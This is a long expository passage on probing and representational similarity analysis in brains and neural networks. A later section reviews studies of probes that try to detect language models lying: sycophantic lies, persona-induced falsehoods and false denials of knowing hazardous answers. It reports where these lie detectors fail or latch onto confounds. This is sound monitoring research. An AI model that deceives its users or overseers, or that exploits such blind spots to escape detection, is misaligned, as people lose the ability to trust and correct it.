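The man's story stands out, and its nearest neighbour in its row is the story about the woman on the bench. The other three correlations have also fallen, although those patterns have not moved. Each distance appears in two rows, so one unusual item affects every row. The four correlations average 0.20, which differs from the 0.14 for the whole matrix because each row is standardised separately.

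A row may fit poorly because the model is wrong about the item, the recording is noisy, or the label is wrong, as it arguably is for a story about a lonely meal that readers find peaceful. Unlike a classifier's decision value, a good fit doesn't show which end of a scale the item is on. Ratings of how pleasant the stories are would produce the same model RDM as ratings of how unpleasant they are if one scale is the reverse of the other.

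### Trial-level RSA

Huang, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis*, developed the comparison of rows into a statistical method. They compute the similarity between the patterns for every pair of trials, then correlate each trial's row with the matching row of the model. This gives one value per trial, which they call its representational strength. They analyse these values with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows the average to differ between people and between stimuli. They can then test whether the values depend on a condition, such as whether the person later remembered the item, or on a graded property.

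One motivation for the trial-level method was that people contribute unequal numbers of trials. Classic RSA estimates the fit for forgotten objects from 45 pairs if someone forgot ten objects and from 780 if they forgot forty, but a standard *t*-test gives both people equal weight. The trial-level method compares each forgotten object with all the other objects, remembered or not, and its regression accounts for the number of trials.

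In simulations where two conditions did not differ, both methods falsely detected a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. When the conditions did differ, the trial-level method detected the difference more often in many of the scenarios. Its advantage was clearest when the balance of trials between conditions varied from person to person.

The group then analysed fMRI data from 32 people who saw 114 everyday objects once each. The model RDM came from a computer model of visual processing. Across 26 brain regions, the average fits from the two methods were almost identical (*r* = 0.98), but the trial-level method found a significant fit in six regions and classic RSA in four. Thirty of these people later took a memory test. The trial-level method found a better fit for remembered objects than for forgotten ones in four regions, and classic RSA did so in two, only one of which was among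 the four. In four regions, an object's representational strength was also related to how well people remembered its picture on average. Classic RSA cannot directly test such a relation for individual objects.

Nobody knows which regions truly encode the model's features, so finding more regions does not prove that a method is more accurate. The journal eLife published *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis* with an editors' assessment and two anonymous reviews. The editors called the method potentially useful and more sensitive with no loss of precision, but said that several assumptions lacked justification. They also said it was unclear how well the method would work in other experiments.

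The first reviewer objected most strongly to the term "representational strength". A trial's value depends on the strength of the true pattern, on noise and on how well the model describes the region. With only one presentation per object, researchers can't separate these three factors. They have to assume that the model is correct and treat every departure from it as noise, which the reviewer called "somewhat sketchy". If each object appeared at least twice, they could estimate the strength of the true patterns without a model, for example by averaging the cross-validated distances.

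Both reviewers also pointed out that the regression treats the rows as independent when they are not. The first conceded that this did not seem to increase false positives in the simulations. Another objection was that ranking similarities within each row is more flexible than ranking them across the whole matrix, so the method might have found additional regions because it addresses a different question, not because it is more sensitive. The second reviewer found the demonstration convincing but wanted to see the method applied to simpler data sets. A revised version of the paper presents the method as a complement to cross-validated RSA.

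Despite these objections, the method is still a reasonable way to compare how well individual items fit a given model when each item appears only once. But the objections are reasons not to treat a low value as evidence that the brain represented an item weakly.

### Scores for prompts and tokens

A probe on a language model can assign a decision value to each prompt or to each token in a prompt. If the probe misclassifies a prompt, it will normally do so every time, although averaging its scores over several paraphrases might help.

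As with the stories, researchers can compare the probe's scores with graded ratings. The scores of a probe trained on yes-or-no labels may not reflect degrees of the feature. For example, a probe trained to detect anger might give its highest scores to prompts with exclamation marks instead of the angriest ones. The regression that Koster-Hale and colleagues used is a good check here too, because it tests whether scores follow the ratings among prompts that share a label.

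Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold. The detection rate is the share of prompts with the feature that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of prompts without the feature that score above it. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Zero is a natural threshold for a decoder trained on equally common labels, but it may be a bad one if one label is rare or one kind of error is worse than the other.

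### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe is meant to detect prompts in which the user describes a medical emergency, and one prompt in 1,000 does. At some threshold, the probe detects 95% of the emergencies and has a false-positive rate of 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of emergency and other prompts, its accuracy would be 96.5%. In 100,000 prompts from ordinary use, it would flag 95 of the 100 emergencies and 1,998 of the 99,900 other prompts, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

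In general, if a share *π* of prompts has the feature, the share of flagged prompts that really have it is

*π* × detection rate / [*π* × detection rate + (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate].

When the feature is rare, even a small false-positive rate can dominate the denominator. A higher threshold helps, at a price. For illustration, let the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary prompts and 3.7 for emergencies:

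| False-positive rate | Emergencies flagged | Other prompts flagged | Flagged prompts that are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 100 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 49 | 10 | 83% |

All three rows describe the same probe. Researchers often summarise a probe by its area under the curve, the probability that a random item with the feature scores higher than a random item without it. Here it is 99.6% regardless of the threshold or how rare emergencies are, so it is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

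Measuring a very low false-positive rate also takes many ordinary prompts. If a probe flags none of 1,000, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is still about 0.3%, which would mean up to 300 false alarms in the example. The test prompts must resemble those the probe will be used on, because prompts about medical dramas or first-aid courses may score much higher than recipes.

### Calibrated probabilities

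The probabilities from logistic regression are calibrated if, among all the prompts given a probability of 80%, about 80% have the feature. A researcher can check this by grouping held-out prompts by their predicted probability and counting how many in each group have the feature. A logistic curve fitted to scores from separate data can convert a support vector machine's scores into probabilities.

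Calibration depends on how common the feature is. Suppose the emergency probe was trained on equal numbers of emergency and non-emergency prompts and gives a new prompt a score of 3. The logistic formula turns this score into a probability of 95%, or odds of about 20 to 1. If only one prompt in 1,000 describes an emergency, we must divide the odds by 999, which leaves a probability of about 2%. This correction is exact only if the original probabilities were calibrated and each kind of prompt is otherwise the same as in the training data. It makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't help the probe separate emergencies from other prompts, because the order of the prompts stays the same.

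Scoring every token creates more chances for false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens and its errors are independent, 39% of ordinary 500-token prompts will contain at least one flagged token. Errors on neighbouring tokens often occur together, so the true figure may be lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-token rate alone. A researcher who flags a prompt whenever any of its tokens scores highly should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each of many ordinary prompts of realistic length.

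## Is the feature in the network or learned by the probe?

A probe's scores depend on the network's activations and on what the probe learned from its training labels. In the four-story system, a probe that multiplies the two units' responses predicts the label "exactly one of positive and intense" perfectly, although the system may never do that multiplication. A language model's activations contain so much detail about the text that a flexible enough probe, with enough training data, can learn almost any labelling of it. High accuracy may then show only that the probe is good at learning.

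Researchers proposed most of the remedies for this problem in 2019 and 2020 and tested them on language models such as ELMo and BERT, both from 2018 and very small by today's standards. The accuracies they reported are now mainly of historical interest, but their arguments apply to any network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe does when the labels don't depend on grammar. In the real task, the probe assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word from the activations and remembering its tag from training.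 For words that weren't in the training text, it can only guess.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang also probed for each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on ("barked" is the parent of "dog" in "the dog barked"). The control version of this task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which were to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These are some of the results for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings:

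| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

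For parts of speech, the large nonlinear probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one but was far better at memorising arbitrary tags. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably make them more selective, but shrinking the hidden layer did. For grammatical parents, the nonlinear probe had a larger advantage over the bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together with learned weights. The nonlinear probe kept some of this advantage even after restrictions that made it more selective. Hewitt and Liang therefore think that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

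The flexible probe also often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the flexible probe combined two cues, that the word is a name and that it looks plural, into a distinction that ELMo's representations may not encode. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

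Selectivity is harder to interpret when comparing layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Selectivity rose only because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the probe relies less on word identity. That is plausible, but selectivity could also rise just because a layer loses information about the words, without encoding grammar any better.

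### Do arbitrary labels isolate the probe's contribution?

Control tasks assume that the activations can't contain the answer to an arbitrary labelling, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method reads out features by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier, and other tests in the paper suggested that little of the learning happened in the probe. Yet the method reached 74% on random part-of-speech tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The activations contain the word's identity, which alone determines its random tag.

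Another objection is that memorising is legitimate, since people also have to memorise which words are nouns. Penalising probes for memorising well may favour probes that are bad at learning.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, devotes a section to them, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its control labels exactly as Hewitt and Liang did. But Belinkov notes that the method suits features of words, and that it is less clear what to randomise for features of whole sentences.

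More recent work adapts the control to whatever shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activation patterns from the step-by-step reasoning that language models write. Its probes predict whether copying a pattern into another run of the model will recover the answer. Patterns from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among patterns from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The area under the curve was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

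### The argument that probing can't reveal anything about the network

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be simple. They also argue that a perfect probe would tell us nothing about the network. The argument has five steps:

1. The purpose of a probe is to measure *I*(*T*; *R*), the information that the activations *R* carry about a label *T*.
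2. A probe can only underestimate this on average. The better its predictions, the closer the estimate comes to the truth, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.
3. The network computes *R* from the sentence *S*, and no computation can add information about the label. So *I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).
4. Two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same activations, so one could in principle work out the sentence from the activations. That is also a computation, so *I*(*T*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*).
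5. The two quantities are therefore equal, and the activations carry exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

A perfect probe would produce the same result for every network that satisfies the fourth step, including one with random weights, so the result would describe the language rather than the network. On this view, there is also no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the feature.

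The fourth step ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer, but I don't think that's where the argument is weakest.

The first step is more doubtful, because information may not be what researchers want to measure. Vision scientists, for example, often want to explain how the brain reformats the signal from the retina. The usual reply to Pimentel and colleagues is therefore that probes should measure how easily a later stage could extract the feature.

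Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a reasonable aim, but object that nobody had rigorously defined "ease". The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is large enough.

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. BERT's activations determine which word they belong to, so in theory they carry at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText does. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the best of 50 nonlinear probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The researchers attributed the lower estimates to limited training data. Real probes never have unlimited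 data, so even the most flexible one partly measures how easy the feature is to learn.

### Counting the bits

Description length is one way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0.15 bits if *p* is 0.9 and 6.6 bits if *p* is 0.01. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

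In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels (5.5 bits for 45 tags). She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1),

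where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the labels in the next one. If a probe can learn the feature from a few examples, the code is short. The other version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights directly, each only as precisely as necessary, followed by the labels.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

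| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but the code for the arbitrary tags was much longer. Across ten probe settings, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by code length gave the right order every time.

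Part of this gap is inevitable, because any code for the control task has to transmit an arbitrary tag for every word in the vocabulary. The result is therefore a good check on the measure but provides little evidence about ELMo. A 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which Belinkov describes, is more relevant. It found that a model's predictions tended to follow the features that were easier to extract by this measure.

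### Networks with random weights

Comparing the network with an untrained copy helps show what training contributed. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word embeddings but replaced the layers above them with random matrices. In this experiment, which used a different data set, the online code for parts of speech was 462,000 bits long for the embeddings, 294,000 for the first random layer and 192,000 for the first trained layer. The random layer gave 62% of the reduction that the trained layer gave. It mixes in information from neighbouring words, which helps distinguish the noun "love" from the verb even without training.

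For a harder feature, the type of phrase that a group of words forms, the random layer achieved only 12% of the saving under the online code but 53% under the variational code. Both codes rank the trained layer first every time, but they can differ a lot on how much of the saving comes from training, although Voita and Titov stress that the two agree.

A high probe score on an untrained network shows that the input and the architecture already make the feature easy to read, but the trained network may still have the feature too.

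Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, use probes that aren't trained. They project a network's activations onto 256 random directions that stay fixed while the network learns, and test how strongly the results correlate with the finished network's errors on each item. Since the directions can't adapt, any change in the correlation must come from the network. In a network that learned to judge which way surfaces in a photograph face, the average rank correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.19 during training. In an image classifier, the correlation stayed near its initial level. Trained linear probes sometimes showed a different trend, so a feature can become easier for a probe to learn from the activations without becoming easier to detect along a fixed direction.

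### When the text gives the answer away

Probing an untrained network won't reveal every shortcut, such as negations that occur mostly in the stories about bad events. The simplest check is to train a classifier on surface properties of the text, such as its length and its words, without using the network. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network represents anything beyond those properties.

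Work on benchmark contamination shows how misleading such differences can be. A language model's score on a benchmark is inflated if the questions were in its training data. One proposed test is to train a probe to distinguish the suspect questions from questions that can't have been in the training data. The probe's success is taken as evidence that the activations carry a trace of familiarity. But the unseen questions are often newer, and so differ in topic and style. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026; not the Braun who worked on the elephant networks) cites earlier work in which classifiers with no access to the model separated such sets well. An earlier activation probe had an area under the curve of 0.70 on texts split by date. On models deliberately trained on some of the items from two benchmarks, where the seen and unseen items came from the same source, its area under the curve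 was only 0.54 and 0.52, compared with 0.50 for chance.

Subtracting the accuracy of a surface classifier from that of the probe is one correction, but if the surface classifier is weak, an ordinary difference in wording can still look like memory. Braun simulated data with no trace of familiarity and ran a test based on the largest of these differences across layers. It gave a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 surface features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The larger surface classifier had the same number of items to learn from and was less accurate (57% instead of 65%), so the probe beat it more easily.

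Braun's alternative tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and compares this with a placebo, in which the probe separates two sets of unseen items that differ in some surface property. In real language models, the placebo accuracies also varied between layers, by up to 29 percentage points when the items were split by date. One comparison seemed to show contamination (*p* = 0.0075), but *p* rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for noise in the placebo correction. In the end, none of the tests found contamination, even in the models that were deliberately contaminated, so the procedure may be too insensitive to detect it. A cleaner solution is for benchmark makers to hold back a random part of the benchmark, so that any surface differences between the seen and unseen items are due to chance.

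### Probes and RSA on the same speech networks

RSA with a fixed model RDM has no weights to train, so it can't learn the task. Belinkov describes it as a kind of probe without parameters. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) ran RSA and probing classifiers on the same networks and showed that RSA still needs the other baselines.

They studied three networks that process speech. Two of them, a transformer and a recurrent network, transcribe it, while the third, also recurrent, matches spoken captions to photographs. (A recurrent network processes its input in order and carries information forward from each moment to the next.) For each one, they compared the trained version with a version that had random weights. The feature was phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, and they looked for it both in the activations at single moments and in activations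 pooled over a whole utterance:

| Activations | Probe | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| One moment | Predicts the current phoneme | Tests whether moments with the same phoneme have more similar patterns |
| Whole utterance | Predicts which phonemes occur | Tests whether utterances with similar phoneme strings have similar patterns |

The distance between two strings was the number of single-phoneme edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. Their similarity was 1 minus this distance. "Cat" and "bat" differ in one phoneme out of three, so their similarity is 0.67.

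For whole utterances, both RSA and the probe clearly separated trained from untrained networks, in the recurrent networks from an early layer onwards. Their results differed for single moments. RSA showed only weak correlations and hardly distinguished trained from untrained networks. The probe recovered plenty of information about phonemes, and in the transformer it showed a strong effect of training. In the recurrent networks, however, it did almost as well with random weights, so a researcher who used only this probe would have concluded that training barely mattered there.

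To explain the probe's results, Chrupała and colleagues suggest that a random recurrent network blends each moment with the ones just before it, which makes phonemes easier to classify, while a random transformer blends in the whole utterance at once. They suggest that the RSA result is weak because the model's predictions are yes-or-no and very few pairs of moments share a phoneme. Another possible reason is that stronger differences, such as those between speakers, dominated the distances, whereas a probe can learn to ignore those differences.

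They recommend always testing an untrained version of the network, never relying on a single method, and adding an analysis of whole utterances to the usual analysis of single moments. The first two recommendations follow directly from the results. The third needs some caution, because averaging over time pushes an untrained recurrent network's activations towards zero, which partly explains the clear gap between trained and untrained networks. The two whole-utterance methods also test slightly different things, since only RSA takes the order of the phonemes into account.

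### Which noun does a verb's pattern reflect?

*Picking BERT's Brain* (Lepori and McCoy, 2020) used RSA to compare linguistic hypotheses about a single network. In the sentence "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the subject of "are" is "doctors", but "cars" is closer to the verb. Lepori and McCoy wanted to know which noun has more influence on BERT's activations for the verb. Both nouns probably influence them, so a probe that detects each noun wouldn't show which has more influence.

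They generated about 1,900 such sentences, in which any noun could appear in either position, and built three model RDMs from GloVe vectors, another set of fixed word vectors. Each model combined the verb's vector with the vector for one noun, either the subject, the other noun or a random noun from outside the sentence. The average rank correlations with BERT's RDM were 0.524 for the subject, 0.478 for the other noun and 0.440 for the random one. The random noun's score is so high because all three models include the verb. The subject scored 0.084 above that baseline and the other noun 0.038. In sentences with a relative clause, such as "The doctors that like the cars are ugly", the subject's lead over the other noun was smaller (0.067 against 0.051).

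A similar test found that BERT's activations for a pronoun reflect the noun it refers to more than another noun in the sentence. This held whether the pronoun referred to the nearer noun (as with "himself") or the farther one (as with "him"), so distance can't explain it. All these differences were significant at *p* < 0.001. But the test treated 100 overlapping samples of sentences from the same small grammar as separate measurements, so it gives little assurance that the result holds for other kinds of sentences.

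Lepori and McCoy also tried to answer the question about verbs with probes. They trained a logistic regression to decide whether another word in the sentence was the verb's subject, given BERT's activations for the verb and the other word's GloVe vector. It did no better than always giving the most common answer. This is weak evidence against probes in general, because logistic regression adds up separate contributions from the two vectors and can't check whether they match. A bilinear probe, like the one Hewitt and Liang used for grammatical parents, multiplies the vectors together and could have tested for a match.

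## Reading features from language models, and testing whether the model uses them

Most of the probes in the previous section tested for grammar. Researchers now often probe language models for truth, deception, sentiment or toxicity, partly because reading such features takes little compute and could help them monitor a model. A probe that passes the usual controls can still fail on prompts unlike those in its training set. Even if it works on every prompt, the model may not use the feature.

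### Building a probe

The researcher first writes prompts that differ in the feature and in as little else as possible. For truth, these can be true and false statements about which country a city is in. For honesty, a common method is to put the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general template, which presents a text and asks how much of some concept it contains. The researcher then records the model's activations at the point where the answer would begin.

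The next step is to choose a layer and a token. Most probes read the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that many of these studies use, the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues recorded every fifth layer of this model. They tried training probes on the last token, on every token separately, and on the average over the tokens. They chose the average at layer 33 because probes trained on it transferred well between different kinds of truth, so their transfer scores may be slightly too high.

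The researcher then collects the activations and fits a direction **v**, usually by logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis or the difference of class means. The researcher can also subtract one activation pattern from the other for each pair of prompts and take the main axis along which these differences vary.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new items, then on other topics and formats. To test a different model, the researcher usually has to rebuild the probe for that model from the same prompts, because the two models' units don't correspond. Most of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC near 0 means the probe ranks the items almost perfectly backwards.

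### Truth probes on familiar and unfamiliar data

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics (where "true" meant that the behaviour was acceptable). Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on new items of the same kind and also worked well on the other four.

They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. The model first answered science and mathematics questions on its own, then answered them again for a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. The probes' AUC fell to about 0.55.

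In another data set, the group prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so they labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these data had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. A score below chance makes sense because true statements have opposite labels in the two cases.

One probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on each of them. The kinds therefore had a direction in common, and transfer was poor because training on one kind had failed to find it. But the group tested the joint probe only on kinds it had been trained on, so it might not do well on a new one.

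To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the weights **a** and **b** of probes trained on different data. The ordinary cosine between the weights explained 56% of the variation in AUC. A version that takes into account the covariance **Σ** of the test patterns,

**a**ᵀ**Σb** / √(**a**ᵀ**Σa** × **b**ᵀ**Σb**),

explained 98%. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. If **b** comes from a probe that works almost perfectly on those items, a probe whose scores closely follow it should work well too. The measure explains transfer neatly, but calculating it requires labelled data from the new domain.

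### What else the probes had learned

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes from earlier studies on 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said in its ordinary role as an assistant.

In the easier test, each true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder test, both answers followed the persona prompt. A third test separated truth from obedience. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

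| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The group's new training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

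Only one of the earlier probes scored above chance on the last test, and on another test it ranked answers in almost exactly the reverse order. In much of the usual training data, the true answer also follows instructions or is the one the model is more likely to produce, so a probe can learn any of these properties.

The new training set added questions for which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the new probe's perfect score on the last test unsurprising. Its improvement on the persona prompts is more informative. Some confounds probably remain, because on another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt, despite being nearly perfect on all three of the group's tests for confounds.

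*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a more extreme example of how poorly a probe's performance on familiar data can predict its performance on unfamiliar data. Two probes were perfect on held-out examples from contexts like those in their training data, but on the same set of unfamiliar trials, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Training on a mixture of ordinary and deceptive contexts fixed failures of this kind, raising the AUC to 1.000 where probes trained only on ordinary contexts had scored near zero.

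The wording of replies is another confound. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which models' replies deny knowledge of the answers to hazardous questions that the models can answer. Checking only the text of each reply for such a denial gave an AUC of 0.916, while the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12.

The group then compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Directions built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better on Llama than random directions might. To find a direction for knowledge instead, the researchers had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after each question, so the two sets couldn't be told apart by the reply's wording. The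 resulting direction separated the lies from the identical honest replies on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But the questions still differed, and a classifier given only their text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

### Does a dictionary of directions help?

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few of them. Many of the directions, called latents, respond to something people can name. A probe that uses only a few latents might therefore avoid irrelevant details and transfer better.

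In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents, using 113 yes-or-no data sets and mainly the model Gemma 2 9B. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression on the latents that differed most between the two labels and compared it with five kinds of probe on the raw activations.

With plenty of clean data, the latent-based probe had the best validation score on only 14 of the 113 data sets. Adding it to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. It also gave no advantage on average when data were scarce, labels were unbalanced or many labels were wrong.

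On eight data sets with shifted test items, such as translated prompts, ordinary logistic regression generally transferred better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it responded mainly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", fit the training data but suggested a more general concept than the latent captured.

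The labels can still reveal shortcuts. One of the best latents for recognising AI-generated text responded mostly to punctuation. This helped because the AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the same shortcut by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest.

A weak baseline can make latents look better than they are. In the group's tests, probes that used latents from every token in a prompt beat probes on the last token's raw activations on about 20% of the data sets. The share fell to 9% once the raw-activation probes could use every token too.

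*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders can fail on new combinations of familiar features. This can happen to a linear probe when a layer encodes more features than it has units. Suppose anger moves the activations of a two-unit layer from (0, 0) to (1, 0), legal language moves them by (−0.6, 0.8), and French moves them by (−0.6, −0.8). If each training prompt has at most one of these features, a support vector machine for anger will put its boundary at 0.5 on the first axis. An angry legal letter is at (0.4, 0.8), so the probe classifies it as calm. Adding angry legal letters to the training set would help, but adding more prompts of the same kinds wouldn't.

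### Why decodable does not mean used

Researchers train a probe after they train the model, and nothing in the model depends on the probe. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy to test whether probes find only features that help with a model's task. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations.

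Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein point to the same gap in neuroscience when they argue against the "decoder's dictum". A decoder is the experimenter's tool, so its success doesn't show that any later part of the brain reads the same information from the same patterns. Neuroscientists can sometimes test this by stimulating neurons, but they can rarely control which pattern results. In a language model, a researcher can make an exact change to an activation and run the same prompt again.

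One way to do this is to remove the feature's direction. If **v** has length 1, a pattern **x** becomes

**x** − (**v**·**x**)**v**.

In the four-story system, removing the valence direction (1, 0) turns both (−2, 1) and (2, 1) into (0, 1). A linear decoder can no longer distinguish good events from bad ones, but it can still read intensity. If the system relied on this direction, its behaviour should stop depending on valence.

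Adding a multiple of **v**, often called steering, tests whether increasing the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so researchers should also try random vectors of the same length.

A more controlled intervention, activation patching, swaps activations between prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves an activation from this run and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation carries something that affects the answer. To swap only the part along **v**, the researcher replaces the second prompt's pattern **x** with

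**x** + [**v**·(**y** − **x**)]**v**,

where **y** is the pattern from the first prompt. This keeps the change within the range that real prompts produce along **v**, though the combination with the rest of the pattern may still be unusual.

### Amnesic probing

The best-known early removal experiment, *Amnesic Probing* by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), tested whether BERT uses linguistic features to predict words. A linear probe can usually read a feature from more than one direction, so the group trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

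They removed each feature from BERT's last layer, just before the model predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to parent word | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
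| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The probes found phrase boundaries far more often than the roughly 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not harm word prediction at all. Parts of speech mattered much more. With the word to be predicted hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered prediction accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

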